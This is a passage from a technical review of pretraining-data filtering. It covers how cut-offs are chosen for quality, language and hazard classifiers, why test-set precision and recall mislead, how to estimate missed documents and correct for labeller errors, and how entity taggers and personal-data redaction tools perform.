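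Developers often set the cut-off at a percentile, which doesn't require calibrated scores. *Edu-QuRating* kept only texts above the median on each of three quality scores. This left 16.12% of the corpus, compared with the 12.5% that would pass if the scores were unrelated. When a filter combines several scores this way, the developer can't tell how much text will remain without knowing how the scores are related.

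Calibration also affects estimates of how much unwanted text a filter has left in. If scores match frequencies, the scores of the remaining texts add up to the expected number of unwanted ones. In the earlier table of 1,000 invented texts, a cut-off of 0.8 would leave 960 texts with scores adding up to 153. Only 76 of those texts are toxic, so the estimate would be about twice the true number. Scores that were too low would instead produce an underestimate.

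Using one cut-off for several sources has similar problems. Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2025), in *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training*, scored the same web corpus with a mathematics classifier and a medical one. The mathematics classifier scored 10% of the texts above 2.5 and the medical one 28%, and the researchers concluded that good mathematics text was scarcer. The percentages support that conclusion only if 2.5 stands for the same quality on both scales. The conclusion may well be right, however, since their starting model also did worse on mathematics questions. For *IMU-1* (2026), a small language model, the developers instead set a separate cut-off for each source. In the first stage of training, they required an educational score above 1.75 for PDFs and above 3.75 for code.

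Surana's comment classifier was much less well calibrated on comments that mentioned an identity, so a single cut-off would remove those comments at a different level of risk from other comments.

Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained a quality classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and applied it to French. It ranked French pages much as a French classifier did, with a rank correlation of 0.88, but 90% of the pages scored below 0.027. A cut-off of 0.5 would have discarded nearly all of them. The researchers instead kept the top 10%, and a model trained on those pages was about as good as one trained on the French classifier's selection.

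### FineWeb2's cut-offs, language by language

Earlier multilingual corpora each applied one language-confidence cut-off to every language, 0.7 in mC4 and 0.5 in CC-100. With the language identifier that Penedo and colleagues chose for FineWeb2, a cut-off of about 0.7 would remove 3% of the Arabic pages, 25% of the Telugu pages and more than 70% of the Swahili pages.

They looked for better values by training models. For each of nine languages, they chose cut-offs that removed about 5%, 10%, 15% of the data and so on, along with a few round values such as 0.9. They trained a model with 1.46 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of the text that passed each cut-off, then tested it on a set of benchmarks in that language. After seeing the results, they wrote a formula to set the cut-off for every language in the corpus:

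cut-off = median score − one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9

| Language | Best range in the tests | Data removed in that range | Formula's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.883–0.9 | 5–5.4% | 0.881 |
| Chinese | 0.895–0.937 | 25–30% | 0.742 (missed) |
| French | 0.750–0.932 | 11–20% | 0.820 |
| Hindi | 0.483–0.557 | 5–10% | 0.683 (missed) |
| Russian | 0.8 and above | 3–5% | 0.9 |
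| Swahili | 0.186–0.544 | 50–70% | 0.3 |
| Telugu | 0.701 | 25% | 0.700 |
| Thai | 0.9–0.961 | 3.5–5% | 0.9 |
| Turkish | 0.866 and above | 10–14% | 0.875 |

Penedo and colleagues count seven of the nine as successes. The formula was too lenient for Chinese, removing between 15% and 20% of the data, while the best models were trained with at least 25% removed. It was too strict for Hindi, where the tested cut-off closest to the formula's value gave a benchmark score of 9.3%, compared with 9.8% in the best range and 9.7% with no cut-off.

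The seven successes are weaker evidence than they look. The Russian, Swahili and Thai values are the formula's upper and lower limits, so the median and spread did not determine them. The researchers also designed the formula around these nine languages, so the table can't show how well it works for the thousand or so others.

The benchmark scores are also noisy. Raising the Turkish cut-off from 0.704 to 0.724 removed only another 1.1% of the data, but the score fell from 10.3% to 9.3%, then rose to 10.2% at 0.750. In several other languages, the gap between the scores at the best and worst cut-offs is no larger than these swings. The Swahili result is more convincing, because the score rose from 8.8% with no cut-off to 11.6% at 0.544.

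A cut-off based on typical scores will not help if most of the pages labelled as a language are in other languages. Dagbani has about a million speakers, but two terabytes of text were labelled as Dagbani, most of it English and German. Penedo and colleagues fixed this with a cleaner list of common Dagbani words, which removed over 99% of the text.

### How sensitive quality filters are

A small change in the share of pages kept can matter as much as a change of classifier. When Turki and colleagues kept 15% of French pages instead of 10%, the resulting model's average accuracy rose from 40.6% to 42.1%. Retraining the classifier with a different random sample shifted French results by 0.8 points, so the 1.5-point gain is probably real. In Spanish the same change added only 0.4 points. Arabic did best when they kept 56%, but the stricter Arabic filters left so little text that it had to be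 repeated five or ten times in training, which may explain part of the difference.

The best share to keep also depends on how much computation goes into training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compared models trained on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of a corpus. The top 3% was best for a training run of 10²⁰ operations, and the top 30% was best for one of 10²³. On the paper's fitted curve, the best share grows by a factor of about 1.8 for every tenfold increase in computation.

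*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compared a sample of 670 million web tokens with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1%. With enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters performed best on the unfiltered sample. For a full web crawl of 240 trillion tokens, the paper estimates that unfiltered data could overtake filtered data at about 10³⁰ operations, ten million times the most compute used in the comparison of shares. Developers will therefore still need cut-offs, but a cut-off that works best in small test runs may be too strict for the final model.

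### Published cut-offs

*FLUX* (2026), a pipeline for web text, keeps pages with an English score of at least 0.65, the same cut-off as FineWeb2's English predecessor. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), a study of harmful web pages, tested an existing hate-speech classifier at a tuned cut-off of 0.05.

| Source | What the score measures | Cut-off | How the developers chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
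| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology | 0.0105 | Flagged about 5% of the data for the final training stage |
| *DETER* | Medical text | 0.75 | Top documents up to 5% of tokens, for high precision |
| *Dolma* | Hateful or sexual text | 0.4 | Limited how much text the filter removed |
| *Towards Safer Pretraining* | Hate speech | 0.05 | Tuned for the comparison |
| *Perplexed by Quality* | Perplexity under a model of harmful text | 13.51 | Highest F1 on validation data |
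| Wang and colleagues | Quality | 0.5 | Default value, to avoid tuning |
| *IMU-1* | Educational value | 1.75–4.25 | Set for each source and training stage |
| Penedo and colleagues | Language | 0.3–0.9 | Formula based on test models in nine languages |

These cut-offs don't show which filter is strictest. O'Brien and colleagues' cut-off is about a seventieth of the one in *DETER*, yet both filters selected about 5% of the text. Their classifiers were trained on different mixes of documents, which alone would put the scores on different scales. They also handled long documents differently. O'Brien and colleagues used the highest score of any chunk, while the *DETER* researchers averaged the chunks' numerical representations before scoring the document. The *Dolma* developers scored individual sentences.

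Some of the scores are not meant as probabilities. Perplexity has no upper limit, and the educational scores go above 4. A filter keeps pages above the cut-off if the score measures quality, but removes them if it measures toxicity.

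## How the classifiers are tested, and why test scores mislead

Developers test a filter at its cut-off by running it on documents with reference labels, which they treat as correct. The resulting precision, recall and F1 can misrepresent how well the filter works on the corpus, either because the labels are wrong or because the test documents differ from those in the corpus.

### Where the reference labels come from

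The hazardous biology text that experts have labelled covers a narrow range of writing. O'Brien and colleagues took their labels from WMDP, a public benchmark for hazardous knowledge, which has 24,453 papers on risky biology and 66,360 on general biology. Almost all of this is scientific writing, while a web corpus also has lectures, news and exam questions. To add variety, the researchers had a small Llama model rewrite each hazardous paper as a lecture, an exam and an article. The rewrites probably kept most of the technical terms, so they are an easy test for a keyword list. They also make the test set look larger than it is, because its 9,782 hazardous documents come from only 2,444 papers.

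Crowd workers cost less, but they often disagree, especially about toxicity, and they tend to accept a model's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had online workers tag 200 quotations from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. The majority's tags overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when the workers tagged alone, and by 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's tags first. The same GPT-4 tags had an F1 of 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the aided ones. Suggestions can also distort a base rate, as when the number of quotations tagged with one theme rose from 4 to 19. Experts might resist suggestions better, but Schroeder and colleagues didn't test any.

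A strong language model can label pages from the corpus itself, which no panel of experts could do in bulk. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web pages. But models tend to be weakest on rare categories, which are the ones a filter looks for. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) found this on several datasets, including one of toxic text. Small classifiers trained on the model's labels did badly on the same rare categories.

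A model writes synthetic documents to order, so their labels are known in advance. Chen and colleagues produced harmless documents by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ordinary science exam questions, and harmful ones by having a version of it without the usual refusals answer WMDP questions. Few documents made this way are likely to be borderline. The classifier that did best on them, which later failed in training, was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, so the same model wrote the test documents and classified them. Anthropic also found, with a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, that real conversations are often borderline in ways that are hard to reproduce in synthetic data. Some of these were harmless discussions of current events.

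Some labels are only assumptions. Turki and colleagues labelled random web pages as low quality when they trained their classifiers, although some of those pages must be good. If a test set used the same labels, a classifier would score lower for correctly recognising the good pages.

### When the labeller and the classifier share mistakes

Random mistakes in the reference labels usually make a good classifier look worse than it is, but mistakes that the classifier shares make it look better. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test documents are hazardous. A labelling model correctly marks 80 of them, misses 20 that are written as forum posts, and wrongly marks 40 vaccine papers as hazardous. A classifier trained on the same model's labels learns the same mistakes and flags the same 120 documents. Measured against the model's labels, its precision and recall are both 100%, but its true precision is 67%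 and its true recall is 80%.

This is the main danger when models of one family label both the training data and the test data. Using another company's model to label the test data only partly solves the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even across companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the reference labels, weaker models seemed more accurate than they were. Stronger models seemed less accurate than they were, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the reference model had made a mistake.

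Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same thing in recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts n judges with an average error correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

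effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 count as 1.4 independent judges, so two further votes from rival companies add less than half an independent opinion, at least on this task. The errors of small open models were nearly unrelated to those of the leading models (a correlation of 0.07), but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A vote among all eleven models tested was slightly less accurate than a vote among the three leading ones. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted labels to find out which mistakes the judges share. For a corpus filter, those labels would come from people who judged some of the pages without seeing a model's opinion.

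### From the test set to the corpus

Even with perfect labels, precision on a test set isn't precision on the corpus. Let r be the classifier's recall, f its false-positive rate (the share of harmless documents that it flags) and π the base rate. Correctly flagged documents make up rπ of the corpus and wrongly flagged ones f(1 − π), so

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list shows how much this matters. The list flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 biology terms. The researchers tested it on 30,330 documents, of which 10,809, or about 36%, were hazardous. Recall was 98.2% and precision 44.0%. Solving the formula for f gives

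f = (0.982 × 0.356 × 0.560) / (0.440 × 0.644) ≈ 0.69

The list therefore flagged about 70% of the harmless test documents. It can't be flagging harmless documents in the corpus at that rate, because it flags only 8.42% of all pretraining documents.

Calculating precision on the corpus requires assuming a base rate. If 1% of documents were hazardous and recall were still 98.2%, correctly flagged documents would make up 0.98% of the corpus. Dividing that by the 8.42% that the list flags gives a precision of about 12%. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

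| Assumed share of hazardous documents | False-positive rate this implies | Precision on the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 7.5% | 12% |
| 3% | 5.6% | 35% |
| 5% | 3.7% | 58% |

Some evidence supports the 1% row. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74,865 web pages, all flagged by the keyword list, and classed 8,538 of them (11.4%) as hazardous. If these were a fair sample of flagged pages and the labels were correct, precision is close to 12%. But Llama also generated the keyword list, so this isn't an independent check.

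The false-positive rate is so much higher in the test because the test set is full of hard negatives, harmless documents that resemble the category. About two-thirds of the harmless documents came from the benchmark, and most of these were general biology papers and rewrites of them. The other 6,637 were web pages that the list had already flagged, so it was bound to flag them again, and they account for about half of its false positives. Precision was 58.3% on the benchmark documents alone.

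The 1,027 hazardous web pages in the test came from the same pool the keyword list had flagged, so the list couldn't miss any of them. Including them raised measured recall from 98.0% to 98.2% but didn't test whether the list misses hazardous web pages. The 98% describes recall on papers from one collection and rewrites of those papers, and the keywords came from other papers in that collection. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a sign that the filter catches the vast majority of hazardous documents. That may be true, but nobody has measured how many hazardous web pages contain fewer than two of the keywords.

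Hard negatives are still useful for testing whether a classifier can distinguish a weapons protocol from a vaccine paper, which random web pages rarely show. They also help in training. Turki and colleagues got better French and Spanish models after training their quality classifier with negative examples from the third quarter of an earlier classifier's ranking, which were mostly fluent but not very useful. But a false-positive rate measured on hard negatives applies only to those documents, so the rate used in the formula needs to be measured separately on the corpus.

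The base rate of a test set can also strongly affect F1. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) presents a benchmark for deciding whether two company names belong to the same corporate group. In one subset 97.3% of the pairs match, and in another 10.2% do. A program that always answered yes would have an F1 of 0.986 on the first and 0.185 on the second. The benchmark's makers noticed this only after starting to compare F1 between subsets, and then switched to recall.

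Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, found a similar problem with a Polish safety classifier. In their main test set, 97% of the texts fell under "crime". Flagging every text as crime, and as nothing else, gave an F1 of 0.910 across all five categories pooled. With cut-offs tuned on that set, the classifier flagged every safe text as crime, because the set had almost no safe texts.

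AUC measures ranking and doesn't depend on the base rate, so a classifier for a rare category can have a very high AUC but modest precision. The document classifier in *DETER* had an AUC of 0.98 and a best F1 of 0.78.

### Estimating how much a filter missed

A developer can check precision on the corpus fairly easily by sampling a few hundred flagged documents and having people read them. Recall is harder to check because it depends on how many documents the filter missed, and those are scattered among the hundreds of millions it kept.

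The simplest method is to label a random sample of the retained text. Lawyers who search company files for evidence do the same with the documents their search left behind, and they call the share that is relevant "elusion". According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), the field became oddly fixated on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. In a corpus of 400 million documents, an error of two percentage points is 8 million documents.

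Often the sample contains no hazardous documents. The rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, then puts the highest plausible rate at about 3/n, where n is the number of documents sampled at random. If the "true" rate p is that high, the chance of finding none, (1 − p)ⁿ, is about 5%. So if a sample of 3,000 documents contains no hazardous ones, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 400,000 documents out of 400 million.

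How bad that is depends on how many hazardous documents the filter removed. If it removed 4 million, recall is at least 91%. If it removed 40,000, recall could be as low as 9%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which recommends the rule for drug trials that report no side effects, also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. The same question applies to labellers, because one who can't recognise a dangerous protocol will find none in a sample of any size.

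A developer can get more from the labels by sampling each score range separately, as for a reliability diagram, and multiplying the share found in each range by the number of documents in that range. The filter in this invented example removes everything that scores above 0.5.

| Score range | Documents | Labelled | Hazardous in sample | Estimated hazardous documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 (removed) | 4 million | 500 | 250 | 2,000,000 |
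| 0.1–0.5 | 6 million | 500 | 50 | 600,000 |
| 0.01–0.1 | 40 million | 1,000 | 5 | 200,000 |
| Below 0.01 | 350 million | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

This sample contained 305 hazardous documents, whereas a plain random sample of 3,000 from the whole corpus would have contained only about 21. Estimated recall is 2 million out of 2.8 million, or 71%. But by the rule of three, the lowest score range could contain up to 1.05 million more hazardous documents, which would lower recall to 52%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from that range, so extra labels help most there.

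*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends this method for social media companies that must report their error rates. It points out that a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people make the final decisions. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested the method on a search for paragraphs about wages, drawing 60 paragraphs from each of ten score ranges. Over 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the recall estimates was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling.

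Estimates of recall have their own bias, however, because recall is a ratio. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) shows that they are too high on average when the sample from the retained text is likely to contain very few relevant documents. Suppose the lowest range in the example above really held 200,000 hazardous documents. More than half of all samples of 1,000 would contain none, so the developer would usually report a recall of 71% when the true figure was 67%.

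Pinterest uses a continuous version of score sampling to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which had run daily for over a year. Items with higher risk scores are more likely to be sampled but count for less in the estimate, in inverse proportion to their chance of selection. Even the lowest-scoring items have some chance of selection, so that the company can find violations its classifiers missed.

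### Correcting for the labeller's own errors

Dobi and colleagues use a language model to label their samples, so they need to allow for its mistakes. If the labeller has recall r and false-positive rate f, the share of documents it marks as hazardous is p = rπ + f(1 − π). Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

π = (p − f) / (r − f)

Suppose 0.1% of documents are hazardous, and the labeller finds 90% of them but also marks 0.1% of the harmless ones. The uncorrected estimate will be 0.19%, nearly twice the true share, and about half of the marked documents will be harmless. The correction brings the estimate back to 0.1%. Dobi and colleagues therefore care more about the labeller's false-positive rate than its recall for rare categories. In this example, imperfect recall could lower the estimate by at most 10%.

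The correction works only if r and f are known and apply to the documents in question. If the keyword list were used as the labeller, for example, combining its test-set rates with its 8.42% flag rate on the corpus would give an impossible estimate of about −210% for the share of hazardous documents.

Small validation sets also make error rates imprecise. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments in scientific reviews made the same point. On 94 pairs that people had judged different, the model was wrong three times, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The researchers set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the model marked fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a filter for a category with a base rate of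 0.1% would need a much more precise estimate. By the rule of three, showing that the false-positive rate is below 0.1% requires testing 3,000 harmless documents without one false positive.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction also becomes unstable when r is close to f, because it then divides by a number near zero. It also can't help if the labeller marks nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge of customer-service-style AI agents that found only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault. The judge reported no faults in one set of conversations, and no formula could recover the true number from that. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing the corrected figure with an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in r and f, which would at least make such problems visible.

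### What a published validation should state

An outsider could check a filter's test results if its developers published these details:

- The written definition of the category, and who or what applied it. Developers should name any model that labelled or wrote the test documents, and disclose whether it also labelled the training data and whether human labellers saw its suggestions. At Pinterest, most of the labeller's false positives turned out to be borderline material rather than clearly harmless, so the wording of the definition can change the score.
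- The origin of the test documents, including any filter that selected them, and the share that belongs to the category.
- The four counts behind the scores at the cut-off in use: correct flags, false positives, false negatives and correct passes. O'Brien and colleagues published enough to reconstruct all four for the keyword list. Chen and colleagues gave only F1 scores for their classifiers.
- The score of a program that flags everything, as a floor for comparison.
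- The data used to set the cut-off. In *DETER*, the researchers chose it on one set of documents and applied it unchanged to another. Górski and colleagues at first seemed to beat a rival classifier on F1 averaged over categories, but the lead disappeared once they tuned the rival's cut-offs too.
- A search for test documents in the training data. Górski and colleagues found 899 of one benchmark's 900 texts in theirs and dropped the benchmark.
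- The share of the real corpus that the filter flags, with separate figures for large sources, languages and genres.
- The number of flagged and retained documents that people checked, how the developers sampled them, and how many were wrong. Chen and colleagues reviewed flagged documents by hand and found them correctly flagged, but they don't give a number, and reading flagged documents can't reveal the missed ones.

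## Entity taggers and their errors

An entity tagger makes a separate decision about every name on a page, whereas a toxicity filter usually gives the whole page one score. The tagger can therefore make hundreds of errors in a long document. How much an error matters depends on what the tags are used for. Some missed mentions are tolerable when a researcher is counting how often a corpus mentions a city, but not when a developer has promised to remove every patient's name.

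### One sentence with two Buffalos

In the sentence "Allen joined Buffalo in 2018, and he often visits a hospital in Buffalo," the first "Buffalo" is a team, the Buffalo Bills, and the second is a city in New York State. Someone who follows American football knows this, and software can identify both meanings in three steps.

Named entity recognition finds the names in a text and gives each a type. It should mark "Allen" as a person, the first "Buffalo" as an organisation and the second as a place. Many recognisers do this by labelling each token as the beginning, middle or end of a name, as a whole name, or as no name at all. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tagger of this kind for personal data. It has eight categories with four positions each, plus one label for ordinary text, so it chooses among 33 labels for every token.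 A further step picks the best valid sequence of labels, which rules out a name that ends before it begins. Many recognisers also give each name a score, which should be the probability that both its boundaries and its type are right.

Entity linking matches each name in a text to an entry in a knowledge base such as Wikidata. The linker lists candidate entries, which for "Buffalo" might include the football team, the city and the animal, and compares the words around the name with a description of each. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) ran a linker called ReFinED on the Wikipedia article about the quarterback Josh Allen, and it linked one "Buffalo" to the city with a score of 0.98.

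Coreference resolution groups the expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "Allen" and "he", or "Buffalo Bills" and "the team". This step alone doesn't say what the group refers to, so Gottesman and colleagues combine it with the links. For each candidate entity e, they add up the scores that the group's mentions give it, call the total S(e), and convert the totals into shares:

score(e) = exp(S(e)) / Σ exp(S(e′))

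Suppose one mention in a group has a hyperlink to the team (1.0), another has a linker score of 0.9 for the team, and a third is mistakenly linked to the city with a score of 0.98. The totals are 1.9 for the team and 0.98 for the city, which gives the team a coreference score of 0.72. If no mention points to a second entity, the score is always 1.0, even when the only evidence is one link scored 0.3. A coreference score of 1.0 therefore shows only that the mentions don't point to different entities, and the link may still be uncertain.

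### What people use the tags for

Researchers tag entities in a corpus to find out what a model could learn from it, for instance by counting the documents that mention both a poet and the poet's birthplace. Developers use taggers to remove personal data before training, and can also use them to flag documents dense with the names of pathogens, nerve agents or other hazards. Auditors use tags to check other filters, as Stranisci and Hardmeier did when they counted whose names were in the text that toxicity filters had removed.

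### How well the counts hold up

Gottesman and colleagues tagged about 400 million mentions of more than seven million entities across all of English Wikipedia. They wanted to look up every passage that mentions an entity and when in training a model saw it. A passage counts if it contains a hyperlink to the entity's page, or a mention with a linking or coreference score of at least 0.6.

They chose 0.6 using 60 development entities, but the choice made little difference. For the 100 best matches, precision was 98% at every cut-off they tried between 0.4 and 0.8. Further down the ranking, precision varied without a clear pattern. The strictest cut-off had the lowest precision of the five for the top 10,000 matches, at 88%, but the highest for the top 100,000, at 96%. The test measured only precision, so it can't show how many true mentions a stricter cut-off would lose.

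On a separate set of 1,000 entities, precision stayed at or above 97% no matter how many passages were retrieved. Precision fell to 84% with a case-sensitive search for the entity's full name, and to 27% with a search that ignored capitalization and included aliases. One alias listed for Buffalo is "City of Light", which would also match a lot of text about Paris.

The precision figures come from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged whether short extracts mentioned the right entity. Three graduate students labelled 100 mentions as a check, and on a statistical test the model was about as reliable as a randomly chosen student. But the model's instructions required the extract to contain the entity's name or a recognisable part of it, so it couldn't properly assess references such as "he" or "the team". The coreference step, which links such words to entities, is therefore the least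 tested part of the system as well as the least certain. Removing it hardly changed the results, which Gottesman and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of judging these passages.

They also read 112 retrieved mentions themselves and found three errors (2.7%), though with a sample this small the true rate could be from about 0.6% to 8%.

| Text in the article | What it referred to | What the tagger linked it to | Linker's score |
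|---|---|---|---|
| "Ansikte mot ansikte" | A work by the composer Massimo Di Gesu | A 1976 film by Ingmar Bergman | 0.96 |
| "March Ahead" | The theme of a Bangladeshi political movement | *Happy End*, a 1929 musical | 0.93 |
| "George Kilroy" | A man who escaped into the Australian bush | *The Message*, a science fiction story | 0.91 |

These mistakes scored too high for any cut-off in the tested range to catch them. The scores don't prove that the linker is overconfident, because 100 calibrated links scored at 0.95 would include about five errors. For Kilroy, the coreference step also gave a name-based score of 0.91, but it computes this score from the links themselves, so the score reflects the linker's error and isn't independent evidence.

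Wikipedia is easy for a linker to process because its text is clean and it has a page for most of the things it discusses. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, worked mostly with web corpora and used an older linker, DBpedia Spotlight. The linker took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text on a machine with 128 processor cores. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. If a question contained several entities, they used the one that appeared most often alongside the answer. This rule is sensible when the links are right, but it can select a wrong link to a common entity over a right link to a rare one.

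To check the pipeline, Kandpal and colleagues took 300 questions and read one matched document for each. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant, so the precision was about 60%. That figure measures the whole pipeline rather than the linker alone, because a document can mention Dante and Florence, with both links correct, and never say where Dante was born. The check also doesn't show how many relevant documents the pipeline missed. The researchers discarded questions that had no matching documents, treating the lack of matches as a probable linking error.

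The counts are still informative. Models did better on questions with more matching documents, and a model retrained without those documents did worse on those questions. Kandpal and colleagues' comparison of corpora is less secure. They ranked questions by document count in five corpora and found very similar orders, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, and concluded that more varied sources would add little rare knowledge. But they used the same linker on all five corpora. If it misidentifies a name in one, it will probably do the same in the others, which would make the corpora look more alike than they are.

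Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, used the same linker to study whether a model's knowledge depends on the name in the question. The model Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. For each entity, the researchers counted all linked mentions and the mentions under each name.

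They too left out cases with a count of zero, because zero has no logarithm and because a zero might reflect a linking failure or a gap in the corpus. For the models trained on one of the corpora, this left only 4,284 of 30,560 test items, about 14%. The excluded items must include many of the rarest names, which models are most likely to get wrong.

Among the items that remained, accuracy rose with both counts. For an entity's standard name, the total count of the entity predicted accuracy, and the count of the name itself added almost nothing. Nishida and colleagues take this as evidence that what a model learns about an entity under one name carries over to its other names. But the linker could account for some of the pattern. If it often fails to connect "Jack Back" with Guetta, the count for that name is noisy, which tends to make the name's frequency look less important than it is.

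### When errors depend on fame

Linkers usually do better with famous entities, because a long description and many known mentions give them more to match against. Some are also designed to favour famous entities. *Fast End-to-End Wikification* (2019) describes a linker that resolves an ambiguous term by choosing the most common of the pages it could mean. This finds more links but is somewhat less precise, and the mistakes all favour the more common page. For example, text about a lesser-known Buffalo is added to the count for the better-known one.

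Such errors can distort the measured link between how often an entity appears and how much a model knows about it. Suppose a model's accuracy rises by ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of documents about an entity. Suppose also that the linker finds 10% of the documents about the most obscure entities and 95% of those about the most famous. The last column adds 50 false matches to each entity's count, as might happen if its name is also an ordinary phrase such as "March Ahead".

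| True documents | Model's accuracy | Share the linker finds | Measured count | Count with 50 false matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 10% | 1 | 51 |
| 100 | 30% | 40% | 40 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 80% | 800 | 850 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 95% | 9,500 | 9,550 |

From the measured counts, a researcher would conclude that accuracy rises by about 7.5 points per tenfold increase in count, because the missed documents widen the range of counts at the rare end. Including the false matches narrows that range and raises the estimate to 13 points, even though the model and corpus are the same.

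If the linker instead found 60% of documents at every level of fame, all the counts would shrink by the same factor and the estimate would still be ten points. An average error rate is therefore not enough to judge the curve. Kandpal and colleagues' figure of 60% is an average over all their questions, and readers could judge the shape of the curve better with separate figures for rare and common entities.

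Discarding entities with a count of zero further changes the data for rare entities. If each of an entity's ten documents has an independent 10% chance of a correct link, the count will be zero 35% of the time. A researcher who drops those cases loses about a third of these entities, and the rest have an average count of 1.5.

People without an entry in the knowledge base drop out altogether. Stranisci and Hardmeier's list had 10.8 million people, drawn mainly from Wikidata, and in an average sample of about 103,000 documents they found 128,025 linked mentions, grouped by gender and origin:

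| Group | Linked mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Western men | 85,276 | 67% |
| Western women | 22,185 | 17% |
| Post-colonial men | 15,272 | 12% |
| Post-colonial women | 5,292 | 4% |

Nobody can tell from these numbers how much of the imbalance comes from the web and how much from Wikidata, which has its own gaps. The pipeline also discarded names that differed too much from a Wikipedia title, which probably removed nicknames and unusual transliterations. The remaining mentions are mostly of people notable enough to have an entry, with their names spelled in familiar ways, so an audit based on them may not show how a filter affects text about everyone else.

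### Taggers that remove personal data

A redaction tagger must find every private name, but it doesn't have to identify the person. De Bourcy and colleagues list preparing training corpora among the uses of one such tagger, Privacy Filter. On a large synthetic benchmark, its recall was 98% and its precision 94%. Precision rose to 96.8% after they corrected the benchmark's labels, but they corrected only cases where the tagger had marked something that the benchmark hadn't. GPT-5.4 judged whether the benchmark was wrong in these cases, and people confirmed a sample of 100 of the roughly 10,000 corrections. The researchers tried the same for names that the tagger had missed, but GPT-5.4 agreed with people only 85% of the time on those, so they left those labels unchanged.

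According to its model card, Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions, initials and people referred to mainly by title. It may also remove public figures, places or common nouns when the context is unclear. In short test sentences, it found 99.4% of personal names that followed a clue such as "my name is", but 88.5% of names without one. Recall for personal dates was 89% with a clue and 22% without. Training corpora contain many lists, captions and tables, which give few such clues.

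F1 also varied by language, from 0.93 on synthetic Portuguese text to 0.76 on Hausa. On a dataset of invented legal and medical questions, F1 was only 0.55, but it rose to 0.96 after further training on a tenth of that dataset's training texts. The initial score was low partly because the dataset used a narrower definition of personal data, counting only details about the person asking the question.

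In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested redaction on 1,067 real police reports. California requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision without seeing names or mentions of race, so one missed name counted as a failure for the whole report.

| Tagger | Reports with at least one missed name |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Presidio | 71.3% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
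| OpenAI GABRIEL, running GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| bc2, running GPT-4.1 | 2.1% |

Presidio is an open-source tool that combines pattern rules with a name recogniser. Walia and colleagues built bc2 themselves and improved it using errors they found in these same reports, so its 2.1% is probably too low. The figure was 11.1% before those changes. The researchers used another language model, GPT-5.5, to look for the missed names and corrected for its mistakes with a sample of human labels.

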